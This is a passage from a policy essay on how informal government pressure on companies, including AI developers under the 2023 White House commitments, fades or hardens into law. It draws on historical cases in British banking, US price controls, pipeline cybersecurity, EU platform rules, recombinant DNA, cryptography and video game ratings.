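The companies that signed the 2023 commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Biden White House promised to "take decisive action to keep Americans safe". Both statements implied that regulation might follow. If a later government announces that it doesn't want any, companies will lower their estimate of the chance of a law. A developer that spends heavily on hidden security mainly to reassure legislators will then lose its main reason to do so.

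The probability of regulation, p, may drop less than a president's words suggest, because it covers every legislature that could regulate the company. California and the European Union can still act when the federal government won't. A federal promise not to regulate weakens informal influence most when it comes with pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Even then, companies may doubt that the promise would survive a serious accident.

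The nuclear industry illustrates how a credible threat of government action can strengthen self-regulation. American nuclear operators run their own safety association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to King and Lenox, it has twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then inspect the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who studied the industry and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The chemical association had no such partner. But nuclear operators were also fewer and competed less, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the regulator.

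The evidence for AI is mostly testimony. Anthropic wrote that federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth and that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction" at the federal level. The company was explaining why it had dropped a pledge, so it had an interest in blaming the political climate, but its account fits the model.

### Elections and new officials

An informal arrangement depends heavily on the people who made it. Suppose the threatened law could pass only after the next election, and there is an even chance that the next government will drop it. The chance of the law passing then falls from 40 percent to 20 percent, and the most a company will pay to avoid it falls to $20 million. The company therefore refuses to make the promise that would cost it $25 million, even though the current officials are still in office and still mean what they say. Rewards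 also lose value, because an official who offers lighter treatment can't commit a successor to it.

The 2023 commitments went through a change of administration. The next administration revoked President Biden's order on AI, but, as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid the commitments. They remained promises to an administration that had left office, with no mechanism for checking whether they were kept.

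Pre-release testing survived the election better, and the renamed institute kept working with developers by agreement. It had a staff, a budget and test results on hacking and weapons that companies wanted. This suggests that informal influence survives an election more easily when an office maintains it day to day, although two arrangements are too few to establish a rule.

### Developers outside the circle

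Officials can only persuade the companies they deal with. The 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. A newcomer may have little reputation to protect and no government contracts to lose, while a foreign developer has its own government to consider. If an outsider's conduct is likely to lead to a law regardless of what the signatories do, they gain nothing from their $25 million.

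Informal influence is weaker still over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. An official can ask a developer to delay publication, but once the weights are on thousands of computers, the developer can't recall them and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

Dawson and Segerson quote a European Environment Agency survey on free-riding in environmental agreements. It found that small and medium-sized companies do this a great deal when a trade association signs for everyone. The agency thought this might not affect pollution much but could threaten the stability of the whole agreement. In AI, a developer outside the agreement can also threaten the outcome itself, since a single freely available model that helps people make biological weapons could do great harm however careful the other developers are.

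A government can recruit more companies, as the White House did when it went from 7 signatories in July 2023 to 15 that September. But the first group averaged 69 percent in the compliance study, and the second averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues note that both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments. If they are right, a pledge least changes the behaviour of the companies that are easiest to recruit.

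### A government that needs its supplier

A threat to withhold government business works only if the government can do without the supplier. Suppose cancelling a contract would cost a developer $20 million in revenue and cost the agency $50 million in new software, retraining and delay. The developer can see that the agency will probably not cancel. As officials build one company's models into more of their work, switching suppliers becomes more expensive for the agency, and the company gains leverage over the government.

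Governments also depend on developers for information. If a company ended its testing agreement with CAISI, officials would know less about the models that worry them, which gives evaluators a reason to be tactful with developers.

Support for this mechanism comes more from reasoning than from measurement, and developers can also depend on the government. Anthropic has said that the strongest protections for its models will probably need help from national-security agencies. Officials can also choose a penalty that does the government little harm. An export order, such as the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026, restricts access from abroad, so the government can punish a domestic company while still using its product. Dependence may therefore weaken the government's threats as a customer but not its threats to impose export controls, which would push it towards harsher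 tools in a dispute.

### Requests that companies cannot predict

Companies lose the freedom they hoped to gain by cooperating if officials make unexplained requests, ask one developer but not its rival, or change a request a month later. Political philosophers who follow Philip Pettit call this domination, meaning that one party can interfere arbitrarily in another's affairs. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses this idea to assess AI governance by asking whether the people affected by a decision can challenge, review and override it. His examples include defendants who can't inspect the algorithm that influenced their sentence. A developer secretly asked to hold back a model also has nothing to appeal against, and its customers may never learn why the product is late.

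Arbitrary requests from officials can lead a company to support a law it once made costly promises to avoid. Suppose the informal arrangement costs a developer $25 million in promises and carries a 30 percent chance that an official will suddenly block a product, at a cost of $300 million. The expected total is $115 million, so the $100 million statute is now cheaper. It is also more predictable, which matters to investors.

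If this is right, companies that receive unexplained orders should press hardest for published thresholds and a way to challenge the orders in court. Mayer Brown's suggestion that the export-control bureau publish its thresholds is consistent with this. Other evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic states in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers, possibly through national regulation. But its stated reason is the collective action problem, and a developer that already spends heavily on safety would benefit from a law that made its rivals do the same.

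### Fading or hardening into law

Whether weakening influence leads to a law depends on how much the law would add and what it would cost to pass. In the earlier example, a law was worth $150 million to the public, companies' promises already delivered $90 million of that, and legislating cost the equivalent of $80 million. If free-riding, competition and outsiders reduce what the promises deliver to $50 million, the law would add $100 million, more than the cost of legislating, so the government passes it. Under a hostile majority, no law passes even if the promises deliver very little.

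Free-riding, competition and developers outside the informal arrangement lead to regulation where legislators are willing to act, and otherwise let influence fade. A government's promise not to regulate only makes influence fade. Dependence on a supplier does the same, unless a dispute drives officials to issue a direct order. Arbitrary requests make regulation more likely, because companies that want predictable rules stop fighting the bill, which makes it easier to pass. An election can lead to either outcome. Promises that nobody can check are the most deceptive, since officials may go on believing that they are getting the full $90 million until an accident shows otherwise.

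Both outcomes can come from the same document. Anthropic's pledge to pause faded, but its practice of publishing a safety framework did not. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish such frameworks. Publishing a framework is little extra work for a company that already has one, and those legislatures were willing to act. A duty to pause would have been a far heavier burden, and Anthropic had given up on keeping such a commitment alone.

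## Which industries moved from informal oversight to binding rules?

British banks, American manufacturers, American pipeline operators and the largest online platforms in Europe all spent years under informal oversight before governments imposed binding rules. American pipeline operators received a binding order 20 days after one of them shut down its pipeline, while Britain passed a banking law more than five years after its banking crisis began.

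### British banking

Until 1979 anyone in Britain could take deposits from the public without a licence. The Bank of England, the central bank, supervised the established banks with almost no legal power to do so. According to its 1978 paper *Supervision of banks and other deposit-taking institutions*, a small team, the Discount Office, read each bank's annual accounts and interviewed its managers. People in the City of London called this method the governor's eyebrow, because a raised eyebrow from the head of the Bank was supposed to be enough to make a bank change course.

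Bankers listened to the Bank because it could help or hinder their careers. A company that took deposits gained recognitions in stages, such as permission to deal in foreign currency, and the Bank either granted these itself or advised the ministries that did. Only companies that had reached the later stages counted as banks, and they accepted supervision as part of their status. A 1946 law gave the Bank a stronger power, to issue directions to bankers with the Treasury's approval, but it covered only bankers whom the Treasury had named by order. The Treasury never named any, and the Bank never issued a direction, according to a second 1978 paper by the Bank of England, on the crisis that followed.

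Strict treatment of the supervised banks helped their unsupervised rivals grow. In the late 1960s the Bank set ceilings on how much each bank could lend. Non-bank lenders had no ceiling, so they took business that banks had to turn away and charged high rates for it. The Bank tried to bring these "fringe" companies into the system informally. The larger finance houses, which lent for hire purchase, had accepted limits voluntarily from 1965, but others refused. The Bank doubted that it could or should use the 1946 law against them. It also thought that treating them as banks would mislead the public.

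A 1967 law let the Board of Trade, a government department, certify that a company carried on a banking business, so that the company could make personal loans without falling under the laws on moneylenders. The department checked what kind of business a company did but not its quality, yet the certificate gave the impression that the government had recognised the company as a bank.

In 1971 the Bank lifted the ceilings, expecting competition to shrink the fringe. Instead, fringe companies borrowed short-term in the money markets and put much of the money into property. In November 1973 one of them, London and County Securities, could not renew its deposits, and depositors began to withdraw from similar companies. On December 28 a committee of the Bank and the big high-street banks, soon known as the lifeboat, first met. It lent to companies it judged solvent, in effect returning the deposits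 they had lost. It approved support for 26 companies, eight of which later went into receivership or liquidation. By August 1974 the lifeboat had committed nearly £1.2 billion, about 40 percent of the high-street banks' capital and reserves. Those banks refused to commit more, and the Bank took on the extra risk alone.

No law made the high-street banks join the lifeboat, although they had good reason to fear that the panic would spread. The crisis also strengthened the Bank's informal influence for a time. In the summer of 1974 the Bank extended supervision to about 60 companies that were not banks, without any new law. Companies that might have resisted a year or two earlier now "positively welcomed" supervision. They sent detailed figures every quarter and came in for interviews. By 1978 the Bank's supervisory staff had grown from about 15 to about 70.

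The Bank judged its own rescue wholly successful. Historians have trouble checking that judgement because, according to The Property Chronicle, the Bank has destroyed most of its archive on the episode.

If informal supervision had already filled the gap, two rival explanations for why Britain passed a law are the crisis itself and European rules. The *First Council Directive* (1977), published in the Official Journal of the European Communities, records that member states adopted common banking rules on December 12, 1977. These required Britain, which had joined the European Economic Community in 1973, to license every company that took deposits and gave credit.

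The timing doesn't show whether the directive prompted the British plan. The government announced the plan in a White Paper in August 1976, sixteen months before the directive. But the European Commission had already produced its first draft, and governments had been discussing it in Brussels since about mid-1975, so British officials knew what was coming. According to Hansard (1977), the official record of parliamentary debates, Treasury minister Denzil Davies told the House of Commons in January 1977 that the draft was "not of course the only reason" for the plan. Hugh Dykes, an opposition speaker, pointed out that the White Paper did not mention the European Economic Community and hoped the government was not presenting the reform as purely its own idea. When Davies introduced the bill in November 1978, he gave both reasons (Hansard, 1978).

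The directive required licensing, but it did not require the Banking Act's fund to compensate depositors or its limits on who could use the word "bank". Davies had said that these matters were not directly relevant to the directive. Both provisions address what went wrong in 1973, when the public could not tell a bank from a company with a certificate. The crisis therefore probably explains whom the law protected, while the directive better explains why Britain could not keep the improved informal system and why Parliament acted when it did. Countries had two years to comply, and the Act became law on April 4, 1979, eight months before the deadline. Without the directive, the Bank's voluntary system might have lasted much longer, since the Bank thought it was working.

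The 1979 Act barred companies from running a deposit-taking business without the Bank's authorisation, with exceptions such as building societies, which other laws already covered. If a company failed, an industry-funded scheme would cover 75 percent of the first £10,000 of each deposit. A company could appeal against the Bank's decision to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who had to refer the case to an independent tribunal. The company could then go to the courts.

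The Act also preserved much of the Bank's informal oversight. It divided the industry into "recognised banks" and "licensed deposit-takers", and most of the Bank's new powers applied only to the licensed deposit-takers. For recognised banks, supervisors still relied on the honesty and cooperation of the managers.

Johnson Matthey Bankers, a recognised bank owned by a precious-metals group, expanded too fast, lent heavily to a few connected borrowers, and sent the Bank of England late and false reports. On October 1, 1984, the Bank rescued it by taking it over for £1, explaining that a collapse would have threatened the London gold market (Hansard, 1984). By June 1985 the board put the losses at £248 million (Hansard, 1985). Nigel Lawson, the Chancellor, admitted that the supervisors should have acted more promptly. Nobody had told him about a £100 million deposit that the Bank placed in the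 failed company in November 1984.

This time Parliament moved faster. Lawson announced a review in December 1984, received its report the following June, and published a White Paper in December 1985. The UK's *Banking Act 1987* is dated May 15, 1987, just over two and a half years after the rescue. No European deadline forced this change, but the 1979 arrangement had failed in public, the opposition offered to help pass a suitable bill, and Lawson could blame the two-tier design on the previous Labour government.

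The 1987 Act put every deposit-taker in a single category. A bank had to report any exposure above 10 percent of its capital to one borrower or a group of connected borrowers, and had to notify the Bank of England before going above 25 percent. Misleading the supervisors became a crime. Auditors could warn the Bank about a client without breaching confidentiality, and a new board with a majority of outsiders advised the Bank on supervision. The minister who introduced the bill expected banks to go on supplying most information voluntarily (Hansard 1986), but the Bank could now compel any of them to supply it.

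The new rules had a mixed record. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991 amid massive fraud, and Barings failed in 1995 after a trader hid huge losses. Gordon Brown, then in opposition, called the Bank of England "a soft touch for a crooked bank", according to OMFIF's *When the Bank of England rescued Midland* (2020). After Labour won the 1997 election, it took banking supervision away from the Bank. OMFIF's history also describes a less publicised case, in which the Bank rescued Midland, a big high-street bank, after the Bank's head regulator concluded in January 1991 that Midland was close to a crisis. Because successful persuasion usually stayed private while failures became public, the public record probably makes the Bank's informal work look worse than it was.

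### American prices and wages

In January 1962 President Kennedy's economic advisers published "guideposts" for holding down inflation. Wages were to rise no faster than output per worker across the whole economy, and industries with unusually fast productivity growth were to cut their prices. The advisers later put the limit on wage growth at 3.2 percent a year. There was no penalty for exceeding it, so the guideposts' effect depended on how hard a president was willing to push for them.

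In April 1962, the steelworkers' union had just agreed to a modest contract at the Kennedy administration's urging. On April 10, United States Steel raised its prices by 3.5 percent anyway, and other large producers followed, according to the chronology *The 1960s Business and the Economy*. Kennedy denounced the companies on television. The Defense Department began to move orders to producers that had not raised prices, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, and FBI agents woke reporters at night to question them about a steel executive's remarks. United States Steel and the others withdrew the increase within about 72 hours.

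This was a pure regulatory threat, since none of the powers involved had anything to do with prices. But Kennedy also had help from the market, because a few smaller producers, including Inland Steel, held their prices and would have taken customers from the big companies. A president could not count on that kind of help in every industry, and could not realistically involve the FBI after every wage settlement.

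By 1966 workers had less reason to comply with the wage guideposts. Spending on the Vietnam War and low unemployment were pushing prices up by about 3 percent a year, so a worker who accepted a 3.2 percent raise gained almost nothing in real terms. In January New York's transit workers went on strike and won more than the guideposts allowed. According to Time's *The Unguided Guidelines*, President Johnson denounced the settlement although he had done nothing to help end the strike. That summer he intervened in a strike by airline machinists and persuaded the airlines to offer a package worth 4.3 percent a year. Time's *Gone Guideposts* attributed the policy's collapse to this offer, because the president himself had backed it. The machinists rejected the offer and later won a larger one.

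For five years after the guideposts collapsed, nothing replaced them. Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, opposed controls and at first declined even to lecture companies about prices. Inflation continued, and Democrats in Congress wanted him to act. In August 1970 they passed the Economic Stabilization Act in the same bill that renewed the Defense Production Act. It let the president freeze prices, rents, wages and salaries, with a fine of up to $5,000 for a wilful violation. Nixon signed it but made clear that he did not intend to use the power, so the vote let his opponents make him responsible for inflation at little political risk to themselves.

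For a year Nixon kept to that position with one small exception, a committee he set up in March 1971 to hold down pay settlements in construction. His advisers issued "inflation alerts", the second of which, in December 1970, criticised the 13 percent raise that autoworkers had won after a 67-day strike against General Motors. Financial History (2021) calls that alert toothless.

On August 15, 1971, exactly a year after signing the law, Nixon froze nearly all prices, wages and rents for 90 days. Pressure on the dollar explains the date better than construction wages do. Foreign governments were losing confidence that the United States would keep exchanging dollars for gold, and in the speech announcing the freeze, Nixon ended that exchange and imposed a 10 percent surcharge on imports. Both measures would tend to raise prices, and the freeze would help contain those increases. He also faced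 an election the following year. MIT OpenCourseWare's *From Steady State to Atrophy*, a reading on labour relations, attributes the controls to runaway construction wages that threatened to spread to other industries. Those wages were certainly part of the background, but they don't explain the date, because Nixon had dealt with construction five months earlier.

The 1971 wage and price freeze was formal regulation, although it looked like an emergency decree. A meatpackers' union soon sued, arguing that Congress had given the president too much of its power, but a federal court upheld the law authorizing the freeze in October 1971.

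Controls were popular at first, and inflation slowed. In November 1971 Nixon replaced the freeze with two bodies, one to hold pay rises to about 5.5 percent and the other to hold price rises to about 2.5 percent. In January 1973 he made compliance mostly voluntary again by letting companies apply the standards themselves. Food prices then jumped, and in June he imposed a second freeze, on prices only. Some farmers drowned chicks rather than raise them at a loss. His administration lifted the controls industry by industry, and Congress let the law lapse on April 30, 1974.

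Consumer prices rose by about 12 percent that year. The Arab oil embargo and a poor harvest caused much of the increase, but many companies also raised prices as soon as they legally could. The controls seem to have postponed more inflation than they prevented. After the general controls ended, a separate 1973 law kept oil prices under control until January 1981. The guideposts had lasted about four and a half years in practice, and the general controls that eventually followed lasted less than three.

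### American pipelines

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also became responsible for the security of oil and gas pipelines. It published voluntary guidelines for pipeline companies. In 2007 Congress directed it to issue binding regulations if it considered them appropriate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity*, but for fourteen years the TSA decided that they were not appropriate. Electricity companies, by contrast, already had mandatory cybersecurity standards (S&P Global, 2021).

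The TSA's threat was weak because companies had little reason to expect it to act. In 2014 its pipeline security branch had one full-time employee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported weaknesses in the programme in 2018 and 2019, according to its *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2021). Multiple outside calls for mandatory standards had no effect. Companies could also put off a voluntary security review without penalty, as Colonial Pipeline did before 2021.

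On May 7, 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's office computers with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. The company shut down its entire pipeline as a precaution. The line carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, according to CBS News' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack prompts first cybersecurity mandates for nation's pipelines*. Drivers in several states queued for petrol. Colonial paid the hackers $4.4 million.

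The TSA issued its first binding cybersecurity directive for pipelines on May 27, 20 days after the shutdown. According to Power Magazine, operators had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator who could be reached at any hour, report incidents within 12 hours of discovering them, and compare their practices with the old voluntary guidelines within 30 days. PBS's *U.S. pipelines ordered to increase cyber defenses after hack* (2021) reported that fines started at $7,000 a day. The directive required few new protections. It mostly made companies tell the government about their security and check their practices against guidelines they had previously been free to ignore.

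The agency could act quickly because Congress had given it the legal authority in 2007 and an emergency power let it skip the usual public comment period. A new statute after the attack would have taken far longer, if Congress had passed one at all.

The TSA's first two pipeline directives applied only to operators it considered critical, so many pipelines stayed under voluntary guidelines, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). The first directive would expire after a year unless a federal oversight board ratified it, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*.

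The second directive, of July 20, 2021, went much further. It required companies to put specific protections in place, write a recovery plan and have the design of their computer networks reviewed, according to JD Supra. Nextgov's *TSA, Transportation Officials Give Insight into New Cybersecurity Mandates for Pipeline Operators* (2021) reported that the TSA would not publish the text because it considered the details too sensitive. The directive is an awkward case of formal regulation because the public could not read it and outside experts could not judge whether it made sense.

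Operators complained that the TSA had written the second directive in haste, with little consultation, and had borrowed measures that suit office computers. The machines that run pumps and valves often can't be updated on a fixed schedule without stopping the flow of fuel. The TSA accepted much of this. In the spring of 2022 it extended the reporting deadline from 12 to 24 hours. In July it reissued the second directive, this time publicly. The new version set out the results the TSA wanted and let each operator propose how to reach them, in a plan subject to TSA approval.

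The TSA corrected this mistaken rule within a year, although Wu had worried that agencies would be stuck with such rules. This was partly because the directives expired annually, which forced the agency to review them. Annual expiry also left companies without a permanent rule. The TSA renewed the directives each year and did not propose lasting regulations until November 2024, seventeen years after Congress had told it to consider them.

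It is hard to judge whether the rules made pipelines safer, because no attack on the scale of Colonial's had shut an American fuel pipeline before 2021, and none has since.

### Online platforms in the European Union

In April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook data, the European Commission asked online platforms to write a code against disinformation and said it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising trade associations signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation that autumn. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020.

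The signatories promised, among other things, to cut off advertising money to sites that spread disinformation, label political advertisements and close fake accounts. Each company chose which commitments applied to it and reported on its own performance. Before the code took effect, a panel of media companies, researchers and consumer groups convened by the Commission objected that it had no measurable goals and no means of enforcement.

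The Commission applied pressure mainly through publicity. Before the European elections of May 2019, it asked Facebook, Google and Twitter for monthly reports, published them, and complained when they lacked detail. The companies opened searchable archives of political advertisements. But in a September 2020 assessment, the Commission concluded that companies applied the code unevenly across countries, used different definitions, and gave researchers too little data to check their claims.

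Three months later, on December 15, 2020, the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act. The code's failure does not appear to have produced the law, because Ursula von der Leyen had promised a Digital Services Act in July 2019, while campaigning to become the Commission's president and more than a year before that assessment. Europe's basic law on online services dated from 2000. Germany had passed its own law on illegal content in 2017, and if other countries did the same, platforms might have to follow different rules in each one. As with the British banking law, a wider European project was already under way, and the code's shortcomings persuaded the Commission to include disinformation in it.

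The Digital Services Act entered into force in November 2022. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union (EU). The first of these had to comply from late August 2023, nearly five years after the companies signed the code. These platforms must assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and companies can challenge them in EU courts. The law doesn't make false statements illegal, which would have conflicted with the protection of free speech.

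The Commission kept the code and tied it to the new law. In June 2022, 34 signatories agreed on a stronger version with 44 commitments and a standard reporting format. In February 2025, the Commission and the board of national regulators recognised it as an official code of conduct under the Act, effective July 1, 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but auditors now check whether signatories keep their commitments, and the Commission can use the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has reduced its risks. According to the Act's preamble, an unexplained refusal to take part could count against a company in an investigation.

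When a government announces in advance that it will make a voluntary pledge binding, companies have time to reduce their commitments. Some did so as the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation gained legal weight, which made its promises more burdensome. Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous autumn, left the code in May 2023, three months before its duties under the Digital Services Act began. In January 2025, Google told the European Commission that it would drop the fact-checking commitments before the code became official. The code was therefore narrower for some signatories when it entered the legal system than when they signed it in 2022.

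The Act still applied to Twitter after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million, the first fine under the law. The fine was for the paid blue badge that made accounts look verified, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The voluntary code had also covered the last two, and the Commission could now impose fines for them without first deciding what counts as disinformation.

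## Where did informal influence last, or end without a law?

Voluntary oversight gave way to law for British banks and American pipelines, but it does not always do so. In the late 1970s members of Congress introduced a dozen bills on genetic engineering, and none became law. In 1994 Congress threatened to set up its own ratings for video games, then let the industry do it. In cryptography, informal pressure failed and the US government later gave up much of the formal power behind it. In nuclear power, the industry's own inspectors have worked alongside a statutory regulator since 1979.

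### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. According to the National Academies, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences publicly called in 1974 for a voluntary moratorium on such experiments while scientists studied the risks. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) quotes Paul Berg, one of the organisers, as saying that university and industrial laboratories universally observed the moratorium.

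In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research in the United States, issued guidelines based on the agreement in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned others to one of four levels of laboratory, the highest with airlocks and protective clothing. They also called for weakened bacteria that were less likely to survive outside the laboratory, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1977).

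NIH couldn't fine anyone for breaking its recombinant DNA guidelines, but it could withhold money. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, explained in 1981 that NIH could suspend or end its funding for a project that broke them, or for every project at the same institution. A university that received NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to apply the guidelines even to projects that someone else paid for. One laboratory's violation could therefore lead to other laboratories losing their grants, which gave the university a reason to enforce the guidelines. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies that paid for such research adopted the same rules.

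NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to regulations partly because guidelines would be easier to revise. But according to his *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, they clearly needed revision within six months, and NIH had written no procedure for revising them. They stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while lawyers and environmental groups argued about the process. This counts against Wu's view that agencies can correct informal measures quickly.

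NIH grants did not reach private companies. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing laws did not cover all the research and recommended a new one. Environmental Law Reporter described a near consensus that Congress would pass some kind of law. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill cleared its Senate committee that July, and a House bill cleared committee the following spring, but neither reached the floor.

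Scientists lobbied hard against Kennedy's bill. In June 1977, 137 people at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing it, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. By then, several of the biologists who had first raised the alarm thought they had greatly overstated the danger. Members of Congress also disagreed about federal pre-emption. Some supporters of a federal law wanted it to override local rules such as the ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which Time's *Doomsday* reported was slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines.

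The main bills would also have kept NIH's safety standards and extended them to the few private laboratories then doing recombinant DNA research. Once the danger looked smaller and companies said they were following the guidelines, a law would have added little. Fredrickson credits the scientists' appeals with weakening support for a law in Congress, but those appeals might have failed if the evidence of danger had been growing.

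The Office of Technology Assessment gave several reasons why companies complied without a legal duty:

- If someone sued a company for negligence, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of proper care.
- Companies wanted to avoid a statute, and Congress could always revive the idea.
- Drug makers already took similar precautions to keep their products pure, so the extra burden was small.
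- The public debate took place before most companies had invested heavily, so they did not have to rebuild their plants.

The office worried that newer companies, which had not been through the period when a law seemed inevitable, might take shortcuts.

NIH also made compliance safer for companies. From January 1980 a company could ask whether the records it planned to submit would be open to the public, and take them back if they would be. (The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* states that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply, but both the Office of Technology Assessment and Johnson, writing at the time, describe industry's compliance as voluntary.)

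NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated. After the November 1980 revision, about 97 percent of permitted experiments needed no federal registration or review. In 1981 two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the remaining rules a voluntary code without penalties. The NIH advisory committee rejected the proposal in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The guidelines still had a section on voluntary compliance in 1994 (Federal Register, 1994).

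Critics focused on industry. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in 1978 that some leading researchers sat on the boards of companies that hoped to sell the results, and that they could escape the guidelines by taking private money. Patricia King, a lawyer on the NIH committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because NIH appeared to approve companies' projects without having authority over them. In 1979 the committee had voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to make the rules mandatory at institutions without NIH funding, but the responsible cabinet secretary kept them voluntary. The committee then reviewed industrial applications for more than a year before it had an expert on industrial fermentation.

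By 1981 NIH knew of three violations of the guidelines, none dangerous. The Office of Technology Assessment had no evidence of violations by companies, but said some violations might have gone undiscovered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0* credits the scientists' restraint with earning public trust and avoiding legislation. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research did not accidentally cause a new epidemic, though the record would look the same if the original danger had been very small.

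Congress did not need to pass a new law to regulate drugs and other products made with genetic engineering, because existing laws covered them. In 1986 the White House divided these products among the agencies that already regulated drugs, pesticides and crops.

The guidelines also did not address where the research might lead. In 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have created the first babies with edited genomes, although researchers had called for a moratorium on such work. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew and did not stop him. He had also broken Chinese government regulations, and a court sent him to prison for three years.

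### Cryptography

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it benefits when other countries use weak codes. In the 1970s, university researchers funded by the National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. According to Vermeer, the NSA tried and failed to persuade the foundation to stop funding such work.

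In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, warning that a conference on cryptography might violate arms-export rules. He said he was writing as a private member of the institute. Vermeer treats the letter as a notice from the agency, but a Senate committee later accepted that the agency had not ordered it. The researchers had no way to know this at the time. Newspapers portrayed the NSA as harassing scientists, and the conference went ahead.

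In 1979 the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then took the unusual step of discussing the problem in public, and the NSA worked with the foundation and the American Council on Education to hear academics' concerns. In 1981 a study group convened by the council recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Authors could ignore the agency's objections. Vermeer regards the consensus behind this arrangement as the high point of the government's influence, because academics accepted that some national-security review was legitimate and the agency accepted limits on it.

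Voluntary review could not stop a paper from spreading once someone outside the arrangement had a copy. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by one of its cryptographers after the NSA objected, but John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained it, posted it online. The NSA also had no comparable relationship with researchers abroad.

The government had formal power over encryption products because export rules classed strong encryption as a munition. For years, an American company could generally sell encryption software abroad only if its keys were about 40 bits long. In 1997 a graduate student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long. Companies that wanted to sell one version everywhere had a reason to weaken the product they sold at home.

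In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls but leave a copy of each chip's key with the government. Two agencies would each hold half of the key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Buying the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to create a market by buying phones with the chip itself. It would also allow those phones to be exported while blocking exports of rival products of similar strength.

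Ordinary customers had little reason to accept the offer. A foreign buyer was unlikely to choose a phone whose keys the American government held, and encryption without escrow was already available. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get around the escrow feature. Few customers bought the phones. The administration then offered companies temporary permission to export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. This offer still relied on the government's licensing power.

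By then banks and online shops needed strong encryption, so the export rules were hurting a large industry. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Congress considered bills to loosen the controls, and in 1999 a panel of federal judges held that requiring licenses to export encryption source code violated freedom of speech, although the court later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most mass-market encryption of any strength after a one-time review.

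Vermeer thinks the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but says motivated users, probably the ones who worried the NSA most, could still get it. There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales. Some technical standards kept weak "export-grade" options long after the rules had changed, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to those options in 2015 and 2023. The government kept trying to influence encryption in other ways, including attempts to put secret weaknesses into standards, which deepened the distrust.

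Vermeer urges caution about applying this model to AI, partly because governments find knowledge and software much harder to control than physical goods. A company can share a trained AI model's weights as easily as code, but training the largest models takes far more physical chips than cryptographers ever needed.

### Video games

In December 1993, senators held a hearing on violent video games and warned that Congress would regulate the industry if companies could not regulate themselves. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission but offered to drop it if companies set up their own system. The companies created the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994.

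At first a publisher paid $500 and sent the board a 30-minute tape of a game's most graphic scenes, which a small team of adults watched before choosing an age rating. Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie report in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* that nearly all games sold in the United States and Canada now carry a rating. The board can fine publishers up to $1 million for submitting incomplete or misleading material. The main console makers and large retail chains have also generally refused unrated games, so a publisher that tried to free-ride by skipping ratings would have had trouble selling its games.

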